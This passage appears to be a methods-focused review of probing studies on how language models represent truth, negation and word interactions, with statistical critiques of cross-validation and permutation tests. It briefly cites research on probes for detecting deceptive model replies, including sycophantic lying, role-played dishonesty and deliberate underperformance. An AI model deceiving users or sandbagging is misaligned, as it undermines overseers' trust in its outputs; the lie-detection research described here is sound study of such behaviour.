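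This makes it hard to attach a standard error to their mean. Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator computed from a single run of cross-validation gives the right variance on average for every distribution of the data. Suppose, for example, that six scores each have expected value μ and variance v, and each pair has covariance c. The variance of their mean is v/6 + 5c/6. Averaging the squared scores estimates v + μ², and averaging the products of pairs estimates c + μ². Weighting these by 1/6 and 5/6 and adding them estimates the variance of the mean plus μ², but there is no separate estimate of μ² to subtract.

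The textbook formula for the variance of a mean, which divides the sample variance by six, is too low by c on average. Any two scores are correlated because both contain the dot product of the same two interaction vectors. The correlation is about 0.2 when there is no interaction and the noise is equally large in every topic and spread over many dimensions. The true standard error is then about 1.6 times what the formula gives, and a one-sided t-test on the six scores, meant to have a false-alarm rate of 5%, would have a rate of about 13%.

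### Flipping whole topics

A permutation test avoids this problem because it never needs a formula for the standard error. It compares the actual result with the results the same procedure would have given if the topics' interaction vectors had pointed the other way:

1. Calculate the mean held-out score from the actual interaction vectors.
2. Choose a plus or minus sign for each topic, and multiply its whole interaction vector by that sign.
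3. Rerun the entire test, including any choice of layer or other settings, and record the mean score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every combination of signs.
5. The p-value is the share of combinations, counting the actual one, whose mean score is at least as high as the actual mean.

The dependence between scores does not invalidate the test, since every rerun has the same dependence. The researcher can rerun the test from the activations by swapping the labels "affirmed" and "negated" throughout a topic, which reverses the sign of I(d).

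Flipping every topic at once changes nothing. The direction from the training topics reverses, and so does the held-out vector, so their dot product stays the same. The 2^K combinations of signs therefore come in pairs with identical results, and the smallest possible p-value is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{2}{2^K} = \frac{1}{2^{K-1}}.$$

| Topics | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
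| 6 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.002 |

With five topics, no result can reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05. With six, a result can reach it only if its mean is the highest of the 32 distinct means. If one topic has a negative score, flipping that score's sign will usually raise the mean, so significance with six topics generally requires all six scores to be positive.

The limit applies no matter how strong the interaction is. In an earlier example, six topics shared an interaction of length 5 and had an expected held-out score of 2.2. Without any interaction, the mean of the six scores would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.2. A mean of 2.2 is about 11 standard deviations above zero, but the p-value is still 0.031.

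Shuffling the labels of individual sentences within topics can give a much smaller p-value, but it tests the wrong hypothesis. It removes each topic's own interaction along with any shared one, so the shuffled results vary only because of noise. If the six topics have strong but unrelated interactions, the actual mean can easily fall outside that narrow range by chance.

Flipping whole topics also assumes that, if there is no shared interaction, a topic is as likely to have a given interaction vector as its exact opposite. An average of zero does not guarantee this. Suppose nine topics in ten have an interaction of (1, 0) and the tenth has (−9, 0). The average over all topics is zero, so by definition there is no shared interaction. Yet six randomly chosen topics all belong to the majority 53% of the time, and the test then gives its smallest possible p-value. An interaction found in nine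 topics out of ten may be worth reporting, but the report should say "most topics" and not refer to the average.

Careful design can make part of the assumption true. If the researcher tosses a coin to decide between Bhopal and Arequipa, the contribution from the difference between "India" and "Peru" is equally likely to have either sign. The researcher can do the same in every other topic. This works for vocabulary but not for other differences between topics, such as how natural negation sounds.

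### Why interactions can need more data

An interaction is a difference between two differences, which makes it noisier than a single difference. With N sentences divided equally among the four cells, the main effect of truth compares two averages of N/2 sentences each, and has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{N/2} = \frac{4\sigma^2}{N}.$$

σ² is the variance of a single sentence's score. The difference of differences combines four averages of N/4 sentences each, so its variance is 4 × σ²/(N/4), or 16σ²/N. Its standard error is twice that of a main effect, which compares two averages of N/2 sentences each.

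In 2018 the statistician Andrew Gelman turned this into the rule of thumb that estimating an interaction takes 16 times the sample needed for a main effect. The rule assumes that the interaction is half as large as the main effect. With twice the standard error, its signal-to-noise ratio is then a quarter of the main effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so making up the difference takes 4², or 16, times as much data.

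The factor of two between the standard errors does not show up in A and I as defined earlier, because A is half the main effect while I is a quarter of the difference of differences. Both have the same noise. In that notation the required sample grows by (|A|/|I|)², which can be far more than 16 or less than 1:

| Effect of truth in affirmed sentences | Effect of truth in negated sentences | Sample for the interaction, relative to the main effect |
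|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 81 times |
| 1 | 0.6 | 16 times |
| 1 | 0 | Equal |
| 1 | −0.5 | One-ninth |

Gelman's rule is therefore too pessimistic for claims that negation cancels or reverses the effect of truth, but about right for the claim that negation weakens the effect somewhat. If topics differ in their interactions as much as in their main effects, the rule's multiplier of 16 also applies to the number of topics. An interaction half as large as the main effect would then require 96 topics where the main effect requires six.

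Detecting even a strong interaction may take more than six topics. Suppose the true mean score is 0.5 and the variances are those in the earlier table, τ² = 0.25 and σ² = 1. For a one-sided test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting the interaction, the standard error must be no more than about 0.2. That takes 19 topics with two wordings each. With six topics, the standard error would be slightly too large even with unlimited wordings. The test that flips whole topics would also do badly. With six topics and two wordings, each score is positive about 72% of the time, so if the scores were independent, all six would be positive only 14% of the time.

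### Error bars in practice

Gaël Varoquaux showed in a 2018 paper on brain imaging, *Cross-validation failure*, that researchers commonly underestimate the uncertainty in cross-validated accuracy. With 100 samples, the error bars were about ±10 percentage points, and the standard error calculated from the spread between folds was much too small.

A single topic with eight sentences is far noisier. If the scores are unrelated to the labels, an AUROC based on four positive and four negative sentences has a standard deviation of 0.22. An AUROC of 0.875 or more then occurs 5.7% of the time in one topic and about 30% of the time in at least one of six independent topics, so a researcher who singles out the best topic will often find a high AUROC by chance.

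Larger datasets can have the same problem if one class is small. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained probes to detect deceptive responses from a 70-billion-parameter model. In a replication on five smaller models, a single split into training and test data gave AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.97, depending on the random seed. The dataset had 287 dialogues, but the validation set had only about 17 honest dialogues and about 41 deceptive ones. With so few, an AUROC near 0.93 has a standard error of roughly 0.03, which is enough to explain most of that range.

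The replication then switched to five-fold cross-validation before testing any transfer between datasets. The largest Llama model scored 0.9365, below the preset minimum of 0.94. The shortfall of 0.0035 is about a quarter of a standard error, so it hardly matters whether the result fell above or below the minimum.

The transfer results show that the meaning of an error bar depends on the unit being resampled. Probes trained on role-playing dialogues scored between 0.157 and 0.273 on dialogues in which a model deliberately underperformed. The standard errors were at most 0.016, so chance variation among the dialogues cannot explain the reversal. But they came from resampling dialogues within a dataset, so they don't measure how much the result would vary across datasets, of which there were only three. The reversal appeared in all five models, but all five were given the same text, so their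 results are not independent confirmations.

*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) drew a general conclusion from three domains: academia, careers and personal life. The study concerns a single property, whether a prompt contains good or bad news, rather than an interaction between two factors. It used 100 pairs of prompts for each kind of news. Each pair matched a prompt such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today" with a neutral version. Venkatesh ran three small models on the neutral prompt, replaced the activations at one layer with those from the paired good-news or bad-news prompt, and recorded which layer's replacement changed the output most. This layer was typically 53% to 66% of the way through the model for good news and 14% to 27% for bad news.

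Pooling all the prompts gives p-values below one in a billion for this difference. The test treats every prompt as an independent observation, so these p-values are evidence about further prompts in the same three domains. The paper also tests each domain separately, to rule out that one domain's vocabulary drives the result. According to the main text, the difference is significant at the 0.05 level in every domain and model, but the appendix gives a p-value of 0.069 for careers in Qwen2.5-3B.

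That p-value does not show that careers are different. One domain can fall short of significance while another passes, even if the effect is identical in both. Likewise, significance in all three would not show that the effect is equally strong in each. Testing whether the domains differ requires a direct comparison of their effects, which is itself a difference of differences. Venkatesh suggests that people write about careers in more hedged language, which is plausible but would make the size of the effect depend on the domain.

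The study never leaves a domain out. Venkatesh calculated a direction for good news from 50 pairs drawn from the full set and added it to the activations for 50 neutral prompts, such as one about borrowing a library book. This made the output more positive for 92% to 100% of the prompts, depending on the model. The neutral prompts are new, but they contain no good or bad news, so they can't show whether the direction distinguishes the two in a new domain. Venkatesh acknowledges that the direction may be overfitted to its prompts and recommends testing it on other emotional content.

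The existing prompts would make it easy to fit the direction on two domains and test it on the third. But with only three domains, the smallest possible p-value from flipping whole domains would be 0.25. If the same 100 pairs had covered ten domains with ten pairs each, the minimum would have been 0.002.

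## Truth and negation tested across topics

Bürger and colleagues collected about 6,300 statements, half of them negated, and the 48 sentences are a small sample of these, covering the same six topics. They fitted an interaction between truth and negation to five topics at a time and examined it in the sixth. They wanted a robust lie detector and never call what they fitted an interaction, but their study is probably the closest published work to a leave-one-domain-out test of an interaction.

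### Probes that failed on "not"

Azaria and Mitchell had trained a small neural network as a truth probe, using only affirmed statements, and it failed on Levinstein and Herrmann's negated statements. In response, Marks and Tegmark trained some probes on statements about cities and others on the same statements together with their negations. The probes trained with negations did better on other datasets. Most of the gain came from negated statements about Spanish words, a topic that neither set of probes had been trained on.

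It is tempting to take this gain as evidence that truth and negation interact in the same way in both topics. Let A and I be the truth and interaction vectors for cities, and A′ and I′ those for Spanish words. A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmed cities has the direction A + I, and adding the negations cancels I. Before rescaling, the gaps between true and false negated Spanish statements are proportional to

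$$(A+I)\cdot(A'-I') \quad\text{and}\quad A\cdot(A'-I').$$

The second gap is larger by I·I′ − I·A′, which is positive if the two interactions point in similar directions and I is at right angles to A′. But a gain in accuracy is not enough to show a shared interaction, because an unrelated I would also hurt the first probe by adding noise to the scores without widening the gap. An AUROC well below 0.5 for the first probe would be good evidence of a shared interaction.

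Marks and Tegmark also added these vectors to a model's activations while it classified affirmed Spanish statements as true or false. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference-of-means vector from affirmed cities moved the output for false statements 58% of the way towards the usual output for true ones. The vector from cities and their negations moved it 81% of the way. The first vector is 2(A + I) and the second is 2A, so including I seems to have made the intervention less effective. The model's output appears to depend mainly on A, the part of the truth effect that affirmed and negated statements share. This is causal evidence about the main effect of truth in a new topic, but not about the interaction.

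### A general and a polarity-sensitive direction

Each dataset of Bürger and colleagues has one topic and one polarity, the grammatical term for whether a statement is affirmed or negated. They approximate the activation for statement j in dataset i as

$$\hat a_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\,t_G + \tau_{ij}\,p_i\,t_P.$$

Here μ_i is the average activation in the dataset, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmed statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both affirmed and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive truth direction, t_P, points from false to true in affirmed statements and from true to false in negated ones. Bürger and colleagues fit both directions by least squares, minimising the total squared distance between the approximations and the actual activations.

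This is the decomposition of the four cell averages in different notation. τ and p are the earlier a and b, t_G is A, and t_P is the interaction vector I. The main effect of negation has no term of its own because μ_i absorbs it. If half of the statements in each dataset are true and every dataset counts equally, least squares gives

$$t_P = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{d} I(d),$$

the average of the topics' interaction vectors. Even the smallest topic, animals, has 164 affirmed statements, or about 82 per cell instead of two. With a noise variance of 1, this cuts the length of the error in I(d) from about 22.6 to about 3.5.

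Bürger and colleagues learned the two directions from five topics and computed separate AUROCs for the affirmed and negated statements of the held-out sixth. Along t_G, the AUROC was close to 1 for both polarities. Along t_P, the direction mentioned earlier, it was close to 1 for affirmed statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

The t_P result tests the interaction in an unseen topic. Let u be t_P from the five training topics, rescaled to length one. Along u, the effect of truth in the held-out topic is 2u·(A(d) + I(d)) for affirmed statements and 2u·(A(d) − I(d)) for negated ones. An AUROC near 1 for affirmed statements means the first effect is positive, and an AUROC near 0 for negated statements means the second is negative. The first effect minus the second is 4u·I(d), four times the held-out score, so the held-out score must be positive. The result is stronger than the test requires,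 because the interaction must also outweigh the main effect of truth along u. Computing a separate AUROC for each polarity keeps the main effect of negation out of the comparison.

However, the result covers only six partly overlapping topics, so a test that flips whole topics could not give a p-value below 0.031, even with thousands of statements. Bürger and colleagues also chose the layer by looking at several of their datasets, so the held-out topics were not completely independent of that choice. But they chose it for how well it separated true from false statements, not for agreement between interactions, so I don't expect this to explain such extreme AUROCs. They found similar patterns in five other models, so the result is probably not specific to one model, but this does not increase the number of topics tested.

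### What the accuracies on new material measure

The best-known figures from this work concern a lie detector called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). Its training has four steps:

1. Learn t_G by the least-squares fit.
2. Use logistic regression to learn a direction that points from negated to affirmed statements.
3. Project the activations onto these two directions.
4. Train a logistic regression on the resulting pairs of numbers.

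The detector uses the polarity direction because affirmed and negated statements need slightly different thresholds. This direction represents the main effect of negation. The detector does not use t_P.

Bürger and colleagues compared TTPD with three other methods: logistic regression on the full activations, a difference-of-means probe with a fitted threshold, and contrast-consistent search, which needs pairs of opposite statements but no truth labels. In the first comparison they left out one topic at a time. In the second they trained on the simple statements and tested on a model's replies in role-playing scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. They counted only the 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies.

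| Method | Accuracy, topic left out | Accuracy, role-playing replies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% ± 0.2 | 93.8% ± 1.5 |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% ± 0.7 | 79% ± 8 |
| Difference of means | 92.2% ± 0.4 | 90.5% ± 1.5 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8% ± 6.4 | 73% ± 12 |

They also held out entire types of statement. When trained only on affirmed and negated English statements, TTPD was more accurate than logistic regression on statements joined by "and" or "or", and its accuracy was only a few percentage points lower on German translations than on the English originals. All of these figures measure how well truth classification transfers, so they are evidence about A. They would be much the same if each topic had its own unrelated interaction, as long as these interactions had little effect along t_G. The ± values come from retraining on random samples of the training data, so they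 do not measure how accuracy would vary over new topics.

Some of the errors come from the threshold. TTPD labelled about 200 false statements about cities as true and made no other errors on that topic, although t_G ranked every true statement about cities above every false one. For inventors, the errors came from the ranking itself.

The interaction may not extend to every topic in the collection. Bürger and colleagues projected number comparisons, such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven", onto both directions. True and false comparisons separated along t_G but not along t_P. These sentences are affirmed, so the fitted model predicts that they should separate along both. Calculating I(d) for this topic would require negated comparisons, which are missing, and a main effect could in principle cancel an interaction along t_P. But the simpler explanation is that neither is large there.

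### What remains without the two directions

Two directions do not capture everything about truth. For each dataset, Bürger and colleagues subtracted μ_i and averaged the true and false statements separately. These averages equal ±(A(d) + I(d)) for affirmed statements and ±(A(d) − I(d)) for negated ones. Their first two principal components explain just over 60% of the variance and closely align with t_G and t_P, with cosines of 0.98 and 0.97. Two components would explain only 17% if the twelve datasets had unrelated truth effects of equal length, so the topics share much of their truth effect. The remaining variance, nearly 40%, is either noise or specific to particular topics.

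They also removed the components along t_G and t_P from the training activations and fitted a new truth direction to the affirmed and negated statements about cities. The new direction still separated true from false in held-out statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. They infer that each topic has its own features that correlate with truth.

The success on cities is good evidence for that conclusion. The failure elsewhere is weaker evidence because the method may guarantee part of it. If t_G is the average of the six A(d), removing it has the same effect as centring. The six remainders add up to zero, so on average they point away from each other. The remainders for two topics could still point the same way, but good transfer between all six topics would be impossible. Estimating t_G and t_P without the test topic would avoid this problem. The experiment also covers only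 truth, and nobody seems to have tested whether the leftover interaction for cities carries over to another topic.

When Bürger and colleagues added conjunctions about cities to the training data, the new direction transferred to conjunctions and disjunctions about other topics. Compound statements may therefore share some truth-related structure that t_G and t_P do not capture.

### Why the reversal depends on the layer

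When I is longer than A, a probe trained on affirmed statements gives reversed scores on negated ones, so whether such a probe fails should depend on the relative lengths of t_P and t_G.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* measured the general truth direction (t_G) and the polarity-sensitive truth direction (t_P) at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 on, probes trained on affirmed statements about cities were nearly perfect on new affirmed statements about cities. On negated statements about cities, their AUROC was near 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered in the middle layers. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. Each explained about a third at layer 12, and by layer 16 t_G explained more than t_P.

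These shares predict the reversal quite well. If A and I are at right angles, the gap between true and false negated statements, as a fraction of the gap for affirmed ones, is

$$\frac{\lVert A\rVert^2-\lVert I\rVert^2}{\lVert A\rVert^2+\lVert I\rVert^2} = \frac{0.10-0.38}{0.10+0.38} \approx -0.58$$

at layer 7. With a gap of six standard deviations for affirmed statements, the AUROC for negated ones would be about 0.01. At layer 12 the fraction is 0, so the probe should do no better than guessing. Bürger and colleagues worked at layer 12 of the closely related LLaMA3-8B, and they found that true and false negated statements did not separate along the direction learned from affirmed ones.

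Marks and Tegmark had seen the same progression in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the axis separating true from false statements about cities pointed in the opposite direction to the axis for their negations. The two axes were at right angles further on and lined up in later layers. An interaction that starts out much longer than the main effect and ends up shorter would produce this pattern.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* concludes that the two-dimensional structure reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of how models represent truth. This seems right for cities, but the reversal was measured within a single topic. The experiment therefore can't show whether the same stage occurs at the same depth for other topics, or whether their interactions point in the same direction during that stage.

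### Why it also depends on the model

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, compared eight Llama models on all six topics. They trained on a topic's affirmed statements, tested on the same topic's negated statements, and counted an AUROC above 0.5 as a success.

| Model | Successful topics out of six |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 |
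| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

Bao and colleagues argue that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to attribute the inconsistency to the probes, because it lies in the weaker models. They tried four kinds of probe, including a small neural network like that of Azaria and Mitchell, and from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards the choice of probe made hardly any difference. The probes also did not create the truth direction on their own, since on a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights their AUROCs on statements about animals were between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 on the trained model.

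For a difference-of-means probe, the AUROC in this design exceeds 0.5 when A(d) is longer than I(d). The table therefore counts the topics in which the main effect of truth is larger than the interaction. The interaction can still be large in these topics. If I(d) is 0.9 times as long as A(d), the gap for negated statements has the right sign but is only about a tenth as large as the gap for affirmed ones. The training and test statements contain the same facts, so no topic is held out, and the table does not show whether the interaction is the same across topics.

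The choice of layer also complicates the comparison between models. Bao and colleagues used one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where the two vectors are about equally long for cities. Four successes out of six is roughly what one would expect near this crossover, with some topics just past it and others just short of it. The 70-billion-parameter models may represent truth more consistently, or the crossover may just occur earlier relative to their depth. Running the comparison at every layer would distinguish these explanations.

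### Truth, or pairs that belong together

Marks and Tegmark suggest a less abstract explanation for the reversal, which is that a model may represent how closely two things are associated, such as "Beijing" and "China". True affirmed statements about cities contain a matching city and country, and so do false negated ones ("The city of Bhopal is not in India"). False affirmed and true negated statements contain a mismatched pair. Whether the pair matches is therefore the same variable as the XOR of truth and affirmation.

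With s = τp, so that s is +1 for a matching pair and −1 for a mismatched one, the model of Bürger and colleagues becomes

$$\hat a_{ij} = \mu_i + s_{ij}\,t_P + s_{ij}\,p_i\,t_G.$$

Renaming the factors alone makes t_P the main effect of matching and t_G the interaction between matching and negation. On this reading, early layers represent whether Bhopal and India belong together, and later layers combine this with the word "not" to determine whether the statement is true. A long t_P in the early layers would then mean that the model has not yet combined matching with negation.

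Results on text probability give some support to this reading. In LLaMA-2-70B, the log probability of a statement correlates with its truth at 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for Spanish words, but at −0.63 and −0.89 for their negations. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model still rates "France" as the most likely country. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on nonfactual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely token. These probes did well on affirmed Spanish statements but worse than chance on some other datasets, especially those where truth and probability are negatively correlated. A direction that behaves like t_P can thus come from data unrelated to truth or negation.

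The number comparisons also fit the matching-pair explanation. "Fifty-one" and "sixty-seven" are not a matching pair in the way that Bhopal and India are, so there is no reason to expect true and false comparisons to separate along t_P. Bürger and colleagues instead suggest that the model treats these sentences as neither affirmed nor negated. Inserting "not" into the comparisons would help to decide between the two explanations. True and false comparisons should then separate along t_P, in reverse order, if the "not" makes the model treat them as negated, but they should still not separate if t_P represents matching pairs.

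Leaving out a topic cannot distinguish matching from the XOR, because the two coincide in all six topics. This overlap also makes the results for t_G more relevant than they first appear. If we treat matching and negation as the basic factors, we can count the high AUROCs along t_G for affirmed and negated statements in unseen topics as a successful held-out test of their interaction.

### Other kinds of truth and lying

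Ying and colleagues tested transfer across kinds of truth instead of topics. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on any one of five kinds (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) transferred well to the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts. The probes transferred poorly to two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In sycophantic lying, the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other kind, the model has been instructed to play a dishonest person.

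The AUROC of about 0.28 mentioned earlier, from a probe trained on that second set, can be seen as a result about an interaction between truth and the instruction. It would have been about 0.72 without the inverted labels, so the instruction seems to weaken or rotate the effect of truth without reversing it.

However, the study cannot test the interaction between truth and negation. For four of the five kinds, a language model wrote true claims and then turned them into false ones, sometimes by adding "not" ("Gravity is not the force that keeps planets in orbit around the Sun"). The data therefore contain few true negated statements, and calculating I requires all four cells. The ethical examples, where the reply is "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong", could fill all four cells, but they cover only one domain, and leave-one-domain-out testing needs at least two.

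When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the domains together, it did well on each, including both kinds of lying. They conclude that a general truth direction exists even where transfer between pairs of domains fails. I don't think this follows, because the probe had already trained on examples of each kind of lying, and the earlier example of six topics with unrelated vectors shows that a pooled probe can succeed on every topic without any shared direction. They also raise the possibility that general directions are superpositions of domain-specific ones. In a smaller Llama model, steering along most of the domain-specific directions slightly favoured correct answers to factual questions, while steering along the general direction slightly favoured wrong ones.

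Testing on a kind of lying absent from training is more informative. Probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth reached an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

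## Interactions between words, tested on new names and new domains

Bürger and colleagues tested only the interaction between truth and negation on new topics. Other researchers have tested other interactions on new material. The studies differ in how new the material was and what carried over to it.

### Three strengths of transfer

The strictest requirement is that an interaction has the same direction in the activations for both domains. A researcher calculates the interaction vector in one domain and applies it unchanged in the other, and the held-out score measures how well it transfers.

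A weaker test is whether the geometry matches after the researcher fits an alignment between the domains. This makes sense only for properties with more than two values. If the factors are two months of the year, the interaction is a set of 144 vectors, one for each pair of months. Two domains can have sets with the same lengths and angles even if the sets lie in different parts of activation space. Suppose the vectors for three combinations are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) in one domain, and (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, −1) in another. Each vector is at right angles to its counterpart, so the vectors don't carry over directly, but a quarter turn maps the first set onto the second. Finding the right rotation takes data from the second domain. The test would be trivial for truth and negation, because there is only one interaction vector per topic and some rotation always maps one direction onto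 another.

Finally, an interaction can have the same effect on the model's output in both domains. Testing this requires an intervention, such as adding the vector to the activations and recording how the answers change. Having the same direction doesn't guarantee having the same effect, or the reverse, because later layers may respond to a direction differently in another kind of prompt, and two vectors may differ only in components that don't affect later layers.

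### New names, same colours

In Shu's prompts about two people and their colours, the interaction accounted for 49% to 82% of the energy in the middle layers. Shu calculated this share within each of 64 groups of four prompts and then averaged across groups, so the figures would be just as high if the interaction pointed in a different direction for every pair of names.

To compare directions, Shu used a second set of prompts, such as "Lina wears red. Niko wears blue. Now Lina wears". The person in the last sentence is a third factor, so each group has eight prompts. Shu used 128 groups for training, 32 for development and 64 for testing, with no names shared between the three sets. Shu fitted a single direction to the interaction between the two colours in the training groups, then measured how much of the interaction's energy in the test groups lay along it.

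| Model | Energy along one training direction | Energy within 16 training directions | Expected for one random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 84.9% | 94.3% | 0.13% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79.9% | 94.0% | 0.07% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 89.0% | 97.0% | 0.05% |

The last column is 100% divided by the number of dimensions. The figures for one training direction correspond to cosines of roughly 0.89 to 0.94, which is strong evidence that the interaction lies along much the same line for new names. However, these figures don't depend on the interaction's sign, because energy is a squared length. A group whose interaction pointed in exactly the opposite direction would count as fully covered, even though its held-out score would be negative.

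The interaction also depends little on which person the question is about. It has one part that is the same for both questions and another that changes sign between them. The constant part accounts for 94% of the two parts' combined energy in GPT-2, 87% in Qwen and 82% in Llama.

The direction transfers, but only to new names. The training and test groups use the same four colour pairs (red and blue, for example), sentence template and opening phrases.

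Single words cannot produce this interaction, although "India" and "Peru" could in the sentences about Bhopal. "Red" occurs twice in one of the matching cells, never in the other, and once in each of the two differing cells. If each occurrence adds the same vector to the activation, the main effects fully account for the word's contribution. But a colour word occurs twice only when the colours match, so a response to repetition would look like an interaction between colours.

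Shu used prompts that first define a code in which, say, "crimson" and "cherry" both mean red, so two people can have the same colour category without sharing a word. When they shared a word, the interaction made up 5.5% of the energy in GPT-2, 48% in Qwen and 56% in Llama. When they shared no word, it made up only 0.5%, 6% and 8%. The direction from the original four-prompt groups also distinguished matching categories from differing ones poorly, with balanced accuracies of 50%, 58% and 64% in the three models, where guessing gives 50%. Most of the interaction therefore seems to depend on the repeated word, and only a small part on the shared meaning.

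Allowing three values per person instead of two caused much less difficulty. The same direction then identified matches with a balanced accuracy of 67% in GPT-2 and more than 99% in the other two models.

### What "cross-domain" means for colours and shapes

Shu also reports "cross-domain" interactions in prompts where each of two entities has a colour and a shape, and the question is about one entity's colour or shape. A same-domain interaction is between the two colours or the two shapes, while a cross-domain interaction is between one entity's colour and the other's shape. The term "cross-domain" here does not refer to leave-one-domain-out testing.

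| Model | Same domain, prompt asks about it | Same domain, prompt asks about the other | Colour with shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 40.8% | 42.3% | 0.09% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 59.5% | 58.9% | 1.08% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 57.6% | 58.4% | 0.45% |

The first two columns are nearly equal, so the models combine the two colours even when the question is about shapes. The last column shows that they hardly combine a colour with a shape. The table doesn't show whether a direction fitted on colours transfers to shapes. If the interaction between colours is (1, 0), the table would be the same whether the interaction between shapes is (1, 0) or (0, 1), but the direction would work perfectly on shapes in the first case and fail completely in the second.

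With these prompts, a researcher could test transfer by fitting the direction on colours and scoring it on shapes. But with only two domains, a test that flips whole domains cannot give a p-value below 0.5. Shu says that determining how far such directions transfer would require more attribute domains, values and model families.

### One direction, opposite effects

The direction from the training names also affects the output for new names. Shu removed the part of the colour interaction that lay within the 16 training directions from each test group's activations, and replaced it with a vector estimated from the training groups. Shu then measured how strongly the model favours the colour of the person in question over the other person's colour when the two differ. In all three models, the training vector brought this preference closer to its original value than a random vector of the same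 length or the training vector with its sign reversed did. The advantage over the reversed vector was 0.0003 logits in GPT-2, 0.0075 in Qwen and 0.0122 in Llama. (A logit is a model's raw score for a possible next token, before conversion to a probability.) These effects are small, but the comparison with the reversed vector is evidence that the sign carries over to new names, which the energy figures could not show.

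Shu added one fixed vector, the average interaction from the training names, to the activations for two kinds of prompt, and in Qwen its effect changed sign between them. Direct prompts state each person's colour and ask for it, with "orange" and "purple" as the possible answers. Coded prompts introduce the colour code and ask for the category, with "red" and "blue" as the possible answers. With the same edit size, the vector raised Qwen's preference for the right answer by 0.0030 logits in the direct prompts and lowered it by 0.0022 in the coded prompts. Neither 95% interval includes zero. Both effects were positive in Llama (0.0040 and 0.0015) and in GPT-2, where they were below 0.0001.

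Shu's algebra explains why a reversal is possible. Let a and b be +1 or −1 for the two people's colours, and let r be +1 if the prompt asks about the first person and −1 if it asks about the second. Let m be the logit of one answer minus that of the other. The preference for the right colour is then the average of (ar − br)m over the eight prompts. The edit adds abεv to the activation, which pushes it along v when the colours match and against v when they differ. If κ(a,b,r) is the change in m for each unit of push along v, a small edit changes the preference by

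$$\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,[(ar-br)\,ab\,\kappa] = \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,[(br-ar)\,\kappa],$$

because a² and b² are both 1. If the later layers were equally sensitive to v in all eight prompts, κ would be constant and the change would be zero. The effect on the choice therefore depends entirely on how that sensitivity varies between prompts, and a different kind of prompt can change its sign.

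The coded prompts have 35 tokens instead of 13 to 15, require an extra step, and have different answers, so it is unclear which difference caused the reversal. Llama may also show a reversal, though between different prompts. Strengthening each group's own interaction lowered Llama's preference for the right colour in the "wears" prompts, whereas adding the average vector raised it in the direct prompts about orange and purple. This evidence is weaker than the result for Qwen because the two edits are not identical.

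### Months, hours, weekdays and notes

In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) moved interactions from one domain to another. Their domains are months, hours, weekdays and musical notes, each of which forms a cycle. A prompt might mention an event that lasts from February to May and ask when an equally long event that starts in June will end. If A, B and C are the positions of February, May and June in the year, the model has to compute B − A, which is 3, and add it to C to get September.

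They ran every combination of three months, which makes 1,728 prompts, in ten versions with different names, events and dates. They then split the activation at the last token into eight parts:

$$\phi(A,B,C) = \mu + h_A + h_B + h_C + h_{AB} + h_{BC} + h_{CA} + h_{ABC}.$$

This is the decomposition used for truth and negation, but with three factors instead of two, each with twelve values. The two-way interaction h_AB is the average activation for a pair of months minus the overall mean and the two main effects. The three-way interaction h_ABC is a single activation minus all the other parts.

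The difference B − A cannot appear in a main effect. The design pairs each first month with all twelve differences equally often, so anything that depends only on the difference has the same average for every first month. Any effect of the difference must therefore be in h_AB. Similarly, any effect of the answer must be in h_ABC. The smallest case is a cycle of two, where B − A only indicates whether A and B are the same, and the answer is a three-way exclusive or (XOR).

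In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers numbered from 0, the share of energy in h_AB peaks at layer 15 and starts to fall around layers 17 and 18, where the share in h_ABC rises sharply. At that point h_ABC also starts to depend mainly on the answer, so different combinations with the same answer have similar vectors.

Arora and colleagues tested whether the model uses these parts by intervening at one layer at a time. In one experiment, they subtracted a single interaction from the activation at the last token. In the other, they kept only the overall mean and that interaction. Without any intervention, the right month was among the model's three most likely answers for 85% of prompts.

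| Interaction | Accuracy after removing it | Accuracy after removing everything except it and the mean |
|---|---|---|
| First and second month (h_AB) | Falls most around layers 15 to 17 | Holds until about layer 17, then falls sharply |
| All three months (h_ABC) | Falls sharply after layer 17 | Exceeds the unmodified model after layer 17 |
| Second and third, or third and first | Hardly changes at any layer | Falls sharply from about layers 14 to 15 |

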